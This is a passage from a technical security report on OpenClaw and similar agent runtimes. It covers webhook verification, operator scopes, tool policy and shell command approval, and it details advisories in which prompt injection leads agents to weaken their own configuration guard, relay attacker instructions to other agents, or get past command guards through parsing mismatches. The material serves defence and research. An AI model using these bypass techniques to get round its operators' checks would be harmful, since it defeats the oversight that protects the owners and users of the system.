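Here ‖ joins two strings and ⊕ is bitwise exclusive-or. With SHA-256, K′ is the key padded with zeros to 64 bytes, or the padded hash of the key if the key is longer. The constants ipad and opad are the bytes 0x36 and 0x5c, each repeated 64 times. Nobody can feasibly compute the right code for a new message without the key.

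An attacker who copies a genuine request could still send it again. To prevent this, the platform can sign the time t together with the body b, for example as:

s = HMAC(K, t ‖ "." ‖ b)

The receiver then accepts the request only if all three of these conditions hold:

1. Its own calculation of the code equals s, under a constant-time comparison.
2. The difference between t and the current time is at most a fixed tolerance Δ, such as five minutes.
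3. It has not already accepted the same delivery.

The receiver needs a record of past deliveries because, with the time check alone, an attacker could resend a copied request until the tolerance Δ ran out. The time check lets the receiver delete each delivery from that record once its timestamp has expired, instead of keeping it forever. If the sending platform's clock runs fast, a request can stay valid for up to 2Δ after it arrives, so the receiver should keep each delivery on record for at least that long.

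The receiver must compute the code over the exact bytes it received, because parsing JSON and writing it out again can change the spacing. It must also read the whole body before it can verify the request, so it has to enforce a size limit first. Several OpenClaw handlers once had no strict limit, so a stranger could use up the gateway's memory with oversized requests.

Suwansathit and colleagues recommend HMAC-SHA256 for webhooks, but an adapter has to use whatever method its platform offers. Telegram sends a fixed secret in a header, regardless of the request's body or time, so anyone who obtains the secret can forge any request. The telephone service Telnyx signs its requests with a private key, and the adapter needs only the matching public key, which can't be used to forge requests.

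### How exceptions undo the check

Ten advisories in the February snapshot concern webhooks that accepted requests without proper verification. One affected the adapter for BlueBubbles, a program that gives other software access to iMessage. The adapter accepted any request from loopback, even if the webhook password was wrong or missing. Traffic forwarded by a local reverse proxy also arrives from loopback, so anyone who could reach such a proxy could bypass the password check.

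With such an exception, a request needs either a valid password or a local address. An attacker can get in without the password because requests forwarded by the proxy come from a local address. The same mistake exposed the gateway's own login to web pages, and the fix is to require the password from every address.

The Twilio adapter had a compatibility option for the free version of ngrok, a tunnel service that makes a local program reachable from the internet. With the option on, the adapter could accept requests that failed signature verification. The option presumably existed because Twilio's signature covers the address that Twilio called, and a tunnel can make the gateway see a different one. A safer solution is to configure the public address and verify the signature against it. OpenClaw's documentation called the option "less secure", which understates the risk of letting strangers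 forge calls.

Missing settings had the same effect. The Telnyx adapter accepted unsigned requests if the operator had not supplied a public key, and the Telegram adapter did the same without a webhook secret. OSV's *GHSA-6hf3-mhgc-cm65* (2026) adds that the Telegram adapter could fail at startup to load a secret the operator had set for one account. An operator could detect that problem by sending an unsigned request, but not by reading the configuration. The test request should come from outside, through the proxy, because a request from the gateway's own machine takes a different route.

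Verifying signatures cannot replace checking the sender either. In the Nextcloud Talk case, the platform itself delivered the renamed user's message, so its signature would have been valid.

### Deriving an operator's scopes

Clients that connect to the gateway directly, such as command-line tools and control panels, need limits on what they can do. OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* defines ten scopes, and the table lists the five broadest.

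| Scope | Operations it allows |
|---|---|
| `operator.read` | View status, logs and sessions. |
| `operator.write` | Send messages, invoke tools and relay ordinary commands to nodes. Includes read access. |
| `operator.approvals` | Answer requests for command approval. |
| `operator.pairing` | Approve, reject and revoke devices and nodes. |
| `operator.admin` | Change configuration and install updates. Includes every other scope. |

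A client may state which scopes it wants, but the server has to work out which ones its credential supports. For a user whose identity a trusted proxy or Tailscale has verified, OpenClaw's rule amounts to:

E = ⟨D ∪ G⟩ ∩ ⟨C⟩ ∩ ⟨R⟩

E is the set of scopes the connection receives. D contains the scopes approved for the device, and G contains any that the configuration grants to this user. C is an optional cap sent with the request, and R is the ceiling of the user's role. The angle brackets mean "these scopes and all those they include". The C term is omitted if the request has no cap, and the R term is omitted if the operator has configured no roles.

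If a device has administrator scope, its user's role allows writing, and the request sets a cap of read access, the connection receives read access, the intersection of the three. The request affects the result only through its cap, which can remove access but not add it, so a client can't get more access than its credential allows. OpenClaw applies a similar rule to approvals. Someone who isn't an administrator can't approve an operator's device for a scope they lack themselves.

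### CVE-2026-22172: the client's own claim

CVE-2026-22172 arose because the gateway accepted the scopes a client declared for itself. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22172* (2026), a backend client that presented the shared token or password without a device identity could keep those scopes, including administrator scope. The gateway verified the secret, but nothing on the server tied it to the declared scopes. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.3.12.

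GitLab scores the flaw 9.9 out of 10, but an attacker needed the shared secret to exploit it. On a personal gateway, only the owner should have that secret. The flaw mattered most to operators who had given the secret to a backend service and relied on narrower scopes to limit what the service could do. The high score is easier to justify for them.

The same kind of error appeared in trusted-proxy mode, where, according to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53821*, the gateway accepted declared scopes before it had verified them.

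PraisonAI, another framework for building agents, avoids the problem by keeping a list of tokens and their scopes on the server, so clients cannot grant themselves more scopes. PraisonAI's *gateway operator scopes* also documents that every authenticated client receives all scopes if the operator sets no scope policy.

### Checking scopes on every route

Correct scopes protect an operation only if every route to it checks them. According to OpenClaw's *Identity and roles*, the gateway uses each request's parameters to determine the required scope. For example, a client with read access can fetch the voice settings but needs another scope to include their secrets. The gateway also denies any method that has no assigned scope.

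Older routes checked scopes less consistently. OSV's *GHSA-9p93-7j67-5pc2* (2026) reports that in March the gateway's web route for ending a session gave callers administrator power without checking their scopes. A second advisory on the route followed in April, because clients with only read access could still end sessions through it before version 2026.4.2. A separate method for reporting the status of skills correctly required read access, but its response included secret values from the configuration.

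A client with write scope can send chat messages, and the gateway runs some of them as commands. OSV's *CVE-2026-35621* (2026) describes a command that changed the sender allowlists without rechecking that the client had administrator scope. A client with only write scope could therefore change who was allowed to message the bot. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.3.24.

This was a confused-deputy flaw inside the gateway. The gateway should attach the original caller's scopes to every internal call and check them where the change happens. In July 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-hw9r-h9mr-4jff* (2026) reported another chat route that could bypass administrator checks. This fits Suwansathit and colleagues' finding that OpenClaw tended to enforce trust separately at each point in the code, so repairing one route does not fix the others.

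Write scope covers tools and ordinary node commands across the whole gateway, so two teammates who both have it can affect each other's work even when every route is checked.

### Why a session key grants no authority

The adapter derives each session key by a fixed rule so that messages from the same chat reach the same conversation. Someone who knows the rule may be able to work out the key. The key also appears in URLs, such as the one for ending a session, and servers commonly log URLs.

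It is better to use the key only to select a session and to check separately whether the caller may use that session. If the key were secret, it would be a password shared by everyone in the conversation, and the gateway could not replace a leaked key without breaking the link to the conversation's history.

OpenClaw's own incoming webhooks once omitted that second check. GitLab's *GHSA-hv93-r4j3-q65f* (2026) explains that anyone with a valid webhook token could supply a session key and so send a message into any conversation they chose. The flaw was that the gateway let an outside caller choose the key; the advisory does not blame the keys' predictability. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.12.

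Session identifiers are also untrusted input. Versions up to 2026.2.9 built transcript file paths from these identifiers without sanitizing them, so an authenticated client could make the gateway read or write files outside the session folder.

### Messages between agents

One OpenClaw agent can send a prompt to another agent's session with the `sessions_send` tool. Model providers' interfaces expect user and assistant turns to alternate, so OpenClaw stored the incoming prompt as a user turn. Until version 2026.2.13, it did not record that the prompt came from another agent, so the receiving model could not distinguish it from a message typed by a person.

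If a malicious web page got one agent to message a second, the second agent would receive the attacker's request in the same form as a request from its owner. *GHSA-W5C7-9QQW-6645* (2026), published by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL), classifies this as confusion about where an instruction came from. The danger was greatest in workflows that treated "user" as proof of authority.

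The fix added a provenance field that records whether a message came from an external user, another session, or the internal system. OpenClaw saves the field with the message and keeps the role as "user", so providers still accept the transcript. When it rebuilds the conversation for the model, it puts "Inter-session message" before any turn that came from another agent.

Ordinary code can enforce rules based on this field. For example, OpenClaw's memory function skips turns from other sessions, so it does not save another agent's instruction and later replay it as the user's own. An operator's workflow could also refuse sensitive requests unless they came from an external user.

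The label cannot make the model treat the message with suspicion. The model reads the label as more text and may follow the instruction anyway. The label also records only the last step of the route. In the example, it would correctly identify another session as the source but not mention the web page. If the owner pastes hostile text into a message, the label would still identify the source as an external user.

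Suwansathit and colleagues argue that outside sources cannot forge the field because OpenClaw checks its value against the three permitted ones. That check rejects an invented value, but it would accept a false claim to be an external user. To prevent forgery, the gateway must set the field itself and ignore any value the sender supplies.

Limits on authority can hold even when the model is deceived. In current versions, a hidden sub-agent has the authority of the person who started it, and if a session must run in a sandbox, its child sessions must too. Messaging between independent agents is less restricted, because OpenClaw by default lets an unsandboxed agent read every session and send messages to any of them. An operator can restrict which pairs of agents may communicate, or turn the feature off by setting `tools.agentToAgent.enabled` to false.

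## Tool policy: deciding which tools an agent may call

Once the runtime has identified who is making a request, tool policy determines which tools the agent may use to carry it out. OpenClaw's *Multi-agent sandbox and tools* gives the example of an owner who runs two agents on one gateway. Her personal assistant can use every tool and runs without a sandbox. The other agent runs in a container and answers a family WhatsApp group. It may only read files and send messages to that group.

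### From a profile to a tool call

OpenClaw first chooses a profile, a named list of tools that serves as a starting point. The `messaging` profile contains tools for conversations, for example, and `coding` includes files, the web and the shell. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration*, an agent without a profile starts with every core tool. The runtime then works through these levels, each of which can remove tools:

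1. A profile for the model's provider, such as Anthropic or OpenAI.
2. The global allowlist and denylist.
3. The lists for that provider.
4. The agent's own lists.
5. The agent's lists for that provider.
6. The sandbox's lists, if the session runs in a sandbox.
7. The sub-agent lists, if a sub-agent is doing the work.

The provider levels let an operator give fewer tools to a model she trusts less. Another setting restricts tools according to who sent the current message.

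A list can name a group of tools instead of each tool. For example, `group:fs` covers the four tools that read and change files. Groups save typing, but their contents can change when the operator updates OpenClaw. When the project added a tool called `openclaw`, which delegates setup and repair, it put the tool in `group:automation`, so every existing permission for that group then included it. An operator who wants a stable allowlist should name the tools individually.

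Even single names can mislead. Allowing `write` also enables `apply_patch`, another tool that changes files, for compatible models. Denying `write` does not deny `apply_patch`.

The runtime gives the model the tools that remain after filtering, but it still has to check each call the model makes. Anthropic's kit for embedding Claude Code documents six steps for checking a call: hooks (the developer's own checking code), deny rules, ask rules, the permission mode, allow rules, and a developer-supplied function for calls that are still undecided. A hook can block a call, but a call it approves is still checked against the deny and ask rules.

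### Hiding a tool and refusing its call

A runtime can leave a denied tool out of the list it sends to the model, and can refuse any call the model still makes to that tool. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, a rule that denies a whole tool removes it from the model's context, while a rule that denies only some uses leaves the tool visible and blocks the matching calls. Google's *Policy engine* describes the same distinction for Gemini CLI.

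Hiding a forbidden tool from the model saves space in the prompt and keeps the model from planning to use it. The model may still call the tool if it saw the name earlier in the conversation or on a web page, and a plugin can request a tool without going through the model's list. Refusing the call at execution covers these cases. Refusal alone would be enough for security, but the model would waste turns on calls that cannot succeed.

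A filter also fails if the runtime applies it too early. OpenClaw can take tools from language servers, which analyse source code, and from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which separate programs offer tools to a runtime. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-44998*, versions before 2026.4.20 added bundled tools of both kinds after the policy had filtered the list. Those tools bypassed the profile, the allowlists and denylists, the owner-only restrictions, and the sandbox and sub-agent policies. The rules were sound, and checking them again at execution would have blocked the calls.

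OpenClaw now offers an optional setting, `tools.gatewayPolicy`, in which the operator lists specific tools and, where a tool has several actions, the permitted actions. The model receives a tool description containing only those actions, and the runtime checks the call again before executing it. This check runs after any hooks, so a hook cannot turn a permitted request into a prohibited one. The setting does not cover Codex's native tools.

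### Intersection and override

If every level can only remove tools, the permitted set T is:

T = (P ∩ A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ) \ (D₁ ∪ … ∪ Dₘ)

P is the set of tools in the profile, each A is an allowlist, and each D is a denylist. An allowlist that the operator has not set counts as containing every tool. Adding a list can shrink T but never enlarge it, so nobody can gain a tool by writing a rule at a lower level. The order of the levels does not affect the result.

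Under override semantics, a specific setting replaces a general one. OpenClaw intersects its ordinary allowlists and denylists, but an agent's profile and sandbox list override the global ones.

Suppose a company gives all its agents the `messaging` profile and globally denies `sessions_spawn`, which starts a new session. Someone later gives one agent the `coding` profile. The table shows the result for five tools.

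| Tool | In `messaging` | In `coding` | If both profiles apply | If the agent's profile replaces the global one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `message` | Yes | No | Removed | Removed |
| `sessions_list` | Yes | Yes | Permitted | Permitted |
| `sessions_spawn` | Yes | Yes | Removed | Removed |
| `read` | No | Yes | Removed | Permitted |
| `exec` (shell commands) | No | Yes | Removed | Permitted |

OpenClaw produces the result in the last column, so the agent can run shell commands even though the company's global profile has no shell tool. Intersection would be safer but would leave a coding agent unable to code, which is presumably why OpenClaw lets the profile change. The global denial of `sessions_spawn` holds in both columns. A company that wants to keep every agent away from the shell should therefore put `group:runtime` in the global denylist rather than rely on a narrow profile.

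The rules about message senders are easy to get wrong in a similar way. If an agent has its own rule for a sender, OpenClaw uses it instead of the global rule for that sender, even if the agent's rule is empty, so an empty placeholder can cancel a global denial.

Claude Code resolves conflicts differently. For most settings, a value at one level overrides the value at another, but permission rules merge across all levels. A denial in any settings file blocks the call, even if a more specific rule elsewhere allows it. Claude Code also accepts mods, extensions that can take part in permission checks. On a machine with neither centrally managed settings nor a Team or Enterprise login, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule would block, so installing one there effectively gives its author authority over the policy.

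Gemini CLI gives each rule a priority and applies the highest-priority rule that matches. A user's permission can therefore override a built-in denial, while an administrator's rule overrides both. In Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, an assistant for running cloud services, only global rules can deny a tool. According to Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, any user can add a permission for one conversation that overrides a global "ask" rule, so administrators cannot rely on "ask" rules to ensure that a tool call needs approval.

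Runtimes also differ in how they handle an "ask" rule when nobody is present to answer. Gemini CLI denies the call, while Azure SRE Agent approves it in autonomous mode. Docker offers a restricted profile for its own agent that runs safe calls and denies the rest unless a custom rule permits them.

### Mistakes that many levels invite

Each extra level gives an operator another place to set a limit, but also one more to check when a tool unexpectedly appears or disappears. This can lead to mistakes, including one in OpenClaw's own documentation. An example there gives a support agent the `messaging` profile and an allowlist containing only `slack`, and describes the result as the messaging tools plus Slack. Under OpenClaw's stated intersection rule, that allowlist would remove the messaging tools. A separate setting, `alsoAllow`, adds a tool to a profile.

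In Google's documentation, the table of priority levels and the worked examples use different numbers, but the discrepancy is harmless because the ranking is the same. However, project-level policies currently have no effect, so a team that commits a denial rule to its repository gets no protection from it. Rules for an MCP server can also fail silently if the server's name contains an underscore.

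If an allowlist leaves an agent with no tools, OpenClaw stops before it contacts the model, so an operator who misspells the only name in an allowlist soon notices. A misspelt name in a denylist is more dangerous because nothing fails, and the agent can still call the tool the operator meant to deny. Claude Code prints a warning at startup for most deny rules that match no known tool.

Gemini CLI ignores the administrator policies in the standard system directory if an ordinary user could have altered them. This check stops users from adding rules with an administrator's priority, but one wrong file permission also makes Gemini CLI discard the organisation's genuine deny rules. It would fail closed if it refused to start instead.

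According to its documentation, OpenClaw logs which rule removed a tool, so an operator can find out why a tool is missing. The log doesn't show whether a tool she thinks she has denied is still available. To check that, she has to ask the agent to use the tool, then repeat the test in a sandboxed session and through a sub-agent.

### Rules about arguments

What an agent can do with a permitted tool depends largely on how the tool is configured. The family agent needs the `message` tool, but according to OpenClaw, an agent with that tool can by default write to other conversations and other chat platforms. The example configuration keeps the tool but turns both abilities off, so the agent can message only the family group.

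Claude Code has rules for file paths, web domains and some other arguments. Path rules must account for symbolic links, which are file names that point to another file. Claude Code applies an allow rule only if both the requested path and the real file match it, but applies a deny rule if either one matches. A link inside a permitted folder therefore cannot expose a forbidden file outside it. Other runtimes could use the same approach wherever one object has several names.

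Claude Code's rules on individual parameters do not match if a call omits the parameter, so a rule that denies every explicit choice of model still allows the default. Anthropic allows these rules only for denying a call or asking the user to approve it, because one acceptable value does not make the whole call safe. Gemini CLI instead tests a regular expression against all the arguments in JSON form. This is flexible, but a regular expression only compares text and cannot determine which file a path leads to.

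A tool call's arguments sometimes do not contain enough information to decide whether to allow it. In OpenClaw, an operator can forbid the model to create or edit scheduled jobs that run commands while letting it schedule ordinary agent tasks. A request to edit a job may list only the fields that change and leave out the job's type, so OpenClaw also checks the stored job.

Argument rules check only the tool call, so they can miss what a program does once it is running. In Claude Code, a rule against reading a secrets file blocks the file tools and the file commands Claude Code recognises, but not a script that opens the file itself. Only a sandbox can block that. Shell commands are the hardest arguments to check because a single string can start several programs.

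### Keeping the policy out of the model's reach

None of these rules restricts a model that can change them. The runtime blocks the call if a web page leads the model to use a forbidden tool, but if the page first leads the model to remove the rule that forbids it, the runtime allows the call and later sessions start with the weakened policy.

OpenClaw had such a weakness until version 2026.4.23. Its `gateway` tool let the model change the configuration, and a guard rejected changes to settings on a hand-maintained list. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026, GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr), developers introduced new settings that they did not add to the list. A model under an attacker's influence could therefore change settings for command execution, network proxies, credential forwarding and the operator's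 policy, and the changes survived a restart.

Using a denylist to protect settings is an error because it leaves new settings writable by default. If S is the set of all settings and D is the denylist, the model can write any setting in S \ D, including new ones that nobody has added to D. With an allowlist A, the model can write only S ∩ A, so a new setting stays protected until someone adds it to A.

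The fix replaced the denylist with an allowlist. The allowlist covers a few prompt and model settings, and the settings that determine when someone must mention the agent before it replies. The tool rejects any other change before the request reaches the gateway's configuration function.

The GitHub Advisory Database rates the `gateway` tool flaw as high severity, even though only the owner's sessions could use the tool. The reason is that OpenClaw's security model treats the owner as trusted but not the model acting for her. That reasoning is right, since web pages and emails from strangers still reach the owner's agent.

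The guard protected only one route to the configuration. An agent with a shell and no sandbox may be able to edit the configuration file directly. Operators should keep the file where the agent cannot write to it, and should deny the tools that administer the runtime unless a task needs them. In current versions, denying `group:automation` removes `gateway`, the `openclaw` setup helper and the scheduling tool.

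Tool policy can also come from the project folder. Claude Code reads permission rules from the repository it is working in, which a stranger may have written. It applies the repository's deny and ask rules at once but doesn't apply the allow rules until the user trusts the folder. This is sensible because a hostile deny rule can at worst obstruct the work.

### Moving the decision to a separate service

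When the runtime enforces the tool policy itself, anyone who takes over the process or edits its configuration controls the check. Several projects therefore put the decision in a separate program that the agent has no credentials to change.

*AIAUTHZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes one such service, aiAuthZ. The user's software signs each message with a secret key, and the service verifies the signature and records the user as the session's active user. Every tool call must refer to the latest verified message. The service first checks whether the active user's role permits the tool, then checks paths, web addresses, recipients and write sizes, and finally applies a limit on the number of calls. It denies any tool that the policy does not mention.

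The signature helps when several people share an agent. If a guest writes that the owner has approved a deletion, the claim has no effect, because the guest is the active user and that role does not permit deletion. The signature does not help when the owner asks her agent to read a hostile page, because the injected call carries her role and only the argument rules and call limits can block it.

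Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios, ran each scenario five times, and counted a scenario as attempted if the model made the dangerous call in any run. Models tested on all eight scenarios refused between 38% and 100% of them. With aiAuthZ, no dangerous call reached a tool. Kodathala acknowledges that this result follows from the set-up, because the test fixed the caller as a non-owner and the policy denied non-owners the tools in question. The decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds, excluding the network trip to another machine.

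Two of Kodathala's other experiments show more clearly what each part contributes. One used nine cases rebuilt from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which researchers attacked live agents for two weeks. The full design blocked all nine, while a version with argument rules but no signatures missed the five that involved someone posing as another user. The other used the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The attacks failed against both models tested even without a defence, so aiAuthZ could not lower the success rate, although it did block seven calls that served the attacker. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. In this experiment, aiAuthZ blocked calls using a list of known payees, which a runtime could enforce internally.

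An external service can be bypassed by any tool that does not consult it. When Kodathala left the built-in shell, file and web tools of two runtimes switched on, the model carried out the sensitive action with those and never contacted aiAuthZ. There are three remedies, in increasing order of strength:

- A checker that reports overlapping built-in tools in the runtime's configuration.
- A network from which the agent can reach only the service.
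- A credential broker, which keeps passwords and keys on the service and uses them only for authorized calls.

The broker is the strongest because it leaves a tool that bypasses the service with no credentials to misuse. It doesn't protect against actions that need no credentials, such as deleting a local file. By default, aiAuthZ only returns a verdict and relies on the runtime to enforce it.

Companies may already have a policy engine, a program that evaluates authorization rules for many applications. Open Policy Agent (OPA) and Cedar both provide languages for writing these rules. Errico (2026) points out in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* that such engines can decide whether to allow a tool call, but they do not intercept calls, collect the session's history or record what happened. A company using one still needs code that sends every call to the engine and refuses the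 call if the engine does not respond.

AARM is a specification of that surrounding system. Errico proposes four places to intercept actions: a gateway for a tool protocol such as MCP, a library inside the agent's code, the operating system kernel, and the vendor's own product. The specification permits five decisions: allow, deny, modify, ask for stronger authorization, and defer. An agent that starts replacing credentials outside the usual maintenance hours might warrant a deferral, since the available facts do not show whether the action is legitimate. Errico lists no experiment among the paper's contributions, so AARM is useful as a list of requirements but offers no evidence that a system meeting them stops attacks.

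For a single user, a separate service is another machine to maintain and adds little protection beyond good internal rules. It makes more sense where several people share an agent, or where an organisation wants one policy for different runtimes. In either case, the operator has to remove the tools that bypass the service.

### When permitted calls add up to a forbidden result

An agent might be allowed to query a customer database and update a project page on GitHub. If it copies customer records to the page, it leaks them through two permitted calls. A policy that checks each call separately cannot detect this, and stricter lists help only by removing one of the two tools. Kodathala and Errico both recognise the problem.

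A tool policy can bind permissions to a task. A weather query needs network access but no local files, while a local file search needs the reverse. An agent that receives only the permissions for its current task can combine them in fewer dangerous ways. But this requires deciding what each task needs. If the model derives the permissions from text it has read, an attacker can try to influence them, and if an administrator writes them in advance, unusual requests will fail.

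Information-flow rules track where data has come from and restrict where it may go. A simple version gives sensitive data labels and remembers which labels the session has encountered:

Lₖ₊₁ = Lₖ ∪ ℓ(cₖ)

Here cₖ is the session's kth call, ℓ(cₖ) is the set of labels on the data it returns, and Lₖ is the set of labels collected before that call. F is the set of (label, destination) pairs that the task permits. The runtime refuses a call that sends data to a destination d unless F contains (s, d) for every label s in Lₖ. In the example, reading the database adds the label "customer data", so the runtime refuses the update to GitHub unless the task allows customer data to go there.

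In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) combine task permissions with rules of this kind. They wrote 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and eight with several steps, and their full set of rules classified all of them correctly. An ordinary program that enforced the same policy without the rules about combinations still classified all 12 single calls correctly but allowed four harmful sequences. A language model given explicit rules also classified all 20 scenarios correctly. Without those rules, it classified 15 correctly, wrongly blocking four and allowing one that it should have blocked.

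The perfect scores mean little by themselves because the same people designed the scenarios and the rules, as they acknowledge. The drop after removing the combination rules is more informative because it shows that the program had no other way to catch those four sequences. It does not show how often such sequences occur in practice.

ToolGuardian also examines tools before an agent may use them. On 16 tools, half of them malicious variants of genuine ones, its best configuration rejected six of the eight malicious tools and none of the harmless ones. However, it placed restrictions on all eight harmless tools, a drawback for users that the rejection counts don't reflect. Adding source code analysis caught a seventh malicious tool but also caused ToolGuardian to reject two harmless tools with powerful functions.

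Label rules tend to block too much as a session grows. Labels accumulate, so once the agent has read customer data it cannot send anything to GitHub, even a message that contains none of that data. Tracking the data more precisely is difficult because the model mixes everything it reads. CaMeL, a defence that Kodathala summarises, avoids this by turning the user's trusted request into an explicit program before untrusted data can influence the steps. The runtime can then track each value through the program. This design is probably less suited to tasks whose next step depends on what a web page contains.

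Labels also have to stay attached to data when it leaves the session. An agent can save a record to a file or pass it to another agent, and a later session that reads it without its label will treat it as harmless. Ravindran and Deochake tested only short workflows and leave longer histories to future work.

Operators whose runtime has no flow rules can still separate the ability to read private data from the ability to send it out. The family agent has both abilities, since it can read a file and post the contents to the group. Its configuration lets it post to only one chat, so the owner mainly has to make sure the files its sandbox exposes contain nothing the family should not see.

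## Command approval: working out what a command will run

After tool policy allows an agent to use the shell, command approval must work out which programs a shell command will start, and with which arguments, before checking them against an allowlist. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted 470 advisories, 77 of which concern command approval in OpenClaw.

### From text to a decision

The model requests a command as a line of text. The operating system starts a program from an argument list, which contains the program's name and each argument as a separate string. The shell turns the text into one or more of these lists. A guard has to do much of the same work in advance:

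1. Parse the text into words, keeping quoted text together.
2. Split it wherever the shell would begin a new command, such as at `&&`, a semicolon or a pipe.
3. Resolve each program's name to the full path of the file that will run.
4. Unwrap launchers, which are programs such as `timeout` and `nice` that start another program, and examine the program inside.
5. Interpret the options, including which of them take the next word as a value.
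6. Match each program and its arguments against the rules.
7. Allow the line only if every part matches, and refuse or ask if any step was uncertain.

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (Metere, 2026) applies this procedure to agents that submit jobs to supercomputers. The gate follows a command into any script it names, up to a fixed depth. It refuses a job if it finds an argument containing a variable it cannot resolve, an unrecognized option, or an unmatched quotation mark. It also refuses any change to `PATH`, the variable that lists the folders where the shell looks for programs, because this could make an approved name run a different file.

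In Metere's test, planted instructions led agents to attempt 24 job launches. The gate denied all 24 and allowed all 108 legitimate launches. Job launches vary much less than the commands a programmer uses, so a general guard would probably refuse more legitimate work. Metere's gate has a mode that records decisions without blocking anything, so an operator can first measure how much legitimate work it would refuse.

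OpenClaw also splits chained commands and requires every part to match. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25103* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's macOS app, then in beta, could approve a chain based on only part of it. To exploit this, a caller needed write scope and a paired Mac, and the flaw scored only 2.3 out of 10 for severity. Since version 2026.2.22, the app has checked each part separately.

### One command, matched two ways

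Suppose the developer wants to know how many lines of her meeting notes contain the phrase "TODO; later". The model requests this command:

`timeout 30 grep -c "TODO; later" "meeting notes.txt"`

Here `grep -c` counts the matching lines, and `timeout 30` stops the search after 30 seconds. The developer has a rule meant to permit counting with `grep`. The table compares a simple guard, which matches the command's text, with one that matches its argument list.

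| Step | Matching the text | Matching the argument list |
|---|---|---|
| Split the line | Cuts at the semicolon and finds a second command beginning with `later` | Finds one command, because the semicolon is inside quotes |
| Find the files | Finds two words, `meeting` and `notes.txt` | Finds one argument, `meeting notes.txt` |
| Find the program | Finds `timeout` at the start, so a rule for text beginning with `grep -c` fails | Unwraps `timeout` and resolves `grep` to `/usr/bin/grep` |
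| Decide | Refuses or asks | Allows |

The text matcher interrupts harmless work, so the developer may make the rule too broad. For example, a rule that permits any text beginning with `timeout` permits every program that `timeout` can start.

A guard can also lose the boundaries between arguments by turning an argument list back into text. OpenClaw lets an operator restrict a program's arguments with a regular expression, `argPattern`. If the pattern was written by hand, OpenClaw joins the arguments with spaces before testing them. One file called `meeting notes.txt` therefore produces the same string as two files called `meeting` and `notes.txt`. Entries that OpenClaw saves after an approval can use a special separator to keep the arguments apart.

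If the allowlist also contains the same program without a pattern, OpenClaw allows the arguments that the pattern rejected. More seriously, according to the security company Corgea, affected gateways on Linux and macOS ignored the patterns and accepted any arguments for a listed program. An operator can check for both problems by requesting the program with a harmless argument that the pattern should reject and seeing whether OpenClaw allows it.

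### Why the guard and the shell can disagree

Many runtimes parse a command's text to decide whether to approve it, then pass the original text to a shell. Before running the command, the shell replaces variables with their values and wildcards with file names, runs nested commands and inserts their output, and removes quotation marks. If the runtime predicts any of these changes wrongly, the shell runs a different command from the one the runtime approved.

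Let G(s) be the list of commands that the guard finds in the text s. Let B(s, σ) be the list that the shell runs when the machine's files and variables are in state σ. The guard allows s if every command in G(s) matches a rule, but this decision applies to what actually runs only if:

G(s) = B(s, σ)

The guard cannot always calculate B from the text alone, because B also depends on σ. The wildcard `*.txt` matches different files in different folders, and a nested command's output is unknown until it runs. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) defines the problem similarly and finds this double reading in all eight production coding agents tested.

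One consequence was a flaw in OpenClaw's handling of "safe binaries", simple text filters that can run without an allowlist entry as long as they process only piped text and open no files. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28463* (2026) explains that the guard checked the filters' arguments before expansion but ran the command through a shell. The shell could then expand a variable or wildcard into a file name, and the filter would read that file without an approval prompt. OpenClaw now makes the shell treat these arguments as literal text.

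The weakness is common. In *GuardFall*, a survey for the company Adversa AI, Ben Simon (2026) found that ten of eleven open-source agents had a guard an attacker could defeat or no effective guard in at least one documented mode.

### Four assumptions that failed in OpenClaw

In February 2026, OpenClaw repaired four flaws in which the guard misidentified a command. Each repair corrected a different assumption.

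The parser treated a backslash before a line break, inside double quotes, as an ordinary escaped character, but the shell deletes the backslash and the line break and joins the text on either side. The parser could therefore miss a nested command that existed only after the join, and approve the harmless command around it. OpenClaw's guard now treats any such line continuation as a parsing failure instead of imitating the shell more closely. This is a minor restriction because a model can usually write the command on one line. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28460* lists version 2026.2.22 as the fix.

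The second flaw concerned BusyBox and Toybox, programs that each contain many small tools, including a shell, and use their first argument to select one. OpenClaw already looked inside launchers such as `env`, but it treated its list of launchers as complete, and neither program was on it. If a user permanently approved one command run through BusyBox, OpenClaw saved the path of BusyBox itself, so later commands could run something else through BusyBox without a prompt.

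The fix added a function that recognises these programs and reports whether it unwrapped the command or must block it. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25121* gives 2026.2.23 as the fixed version and says the saved approval now applies to the inner program. If OpenClaw cannot unwrap the command safely, it saves no approval. Suwansathit and colleagues note that the developers had to write this module from scratch, which suggests the original design had no general way to handle programs that act as different programs depending on their arguments.

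Abbreviated options caused the third flaw. Many GNU programs accept a shortened form of a long option if only one option begins that way, so `--vers` can stand for `--version`. OpenClaw's guard blocked an option only if it exactly matched a name on a list of forbidden options, so it let abbreviations through, and the program then applied the full option. The flaw could let a command start another program, because one forbidden option of the sorting program `sort` does this.

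The guard now expands abbreviated options to their full names before checking them, and rejects unknown or ambiguous options. The second change matters more because the old list permitted any new option, just as the denylist that once protected OpenClaw's settings permitted changes to any new setting.

The fourth assumption was that a file's name identifies the program. In an optional mode on macOS nodes, an allowlist entry such as `echo` matched any file with that name, so a node would run a repository's own program called `echo` without asking. According to OSV's *GHSA-7f4q-9rqh-x36p* (2026), version 2026.2.22 removed matching by name alone, replaced old entries with their last resolved paths where known, and rejected new entries that were not paths. Default installations were not affected. OSV lists a severity of 7.8 under one version of the scoring system and 5.1 under a newer one. The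 lower score seems fairer, since exploiting the flaw required both the optional mode and an entry without a path.

### What identifies a program

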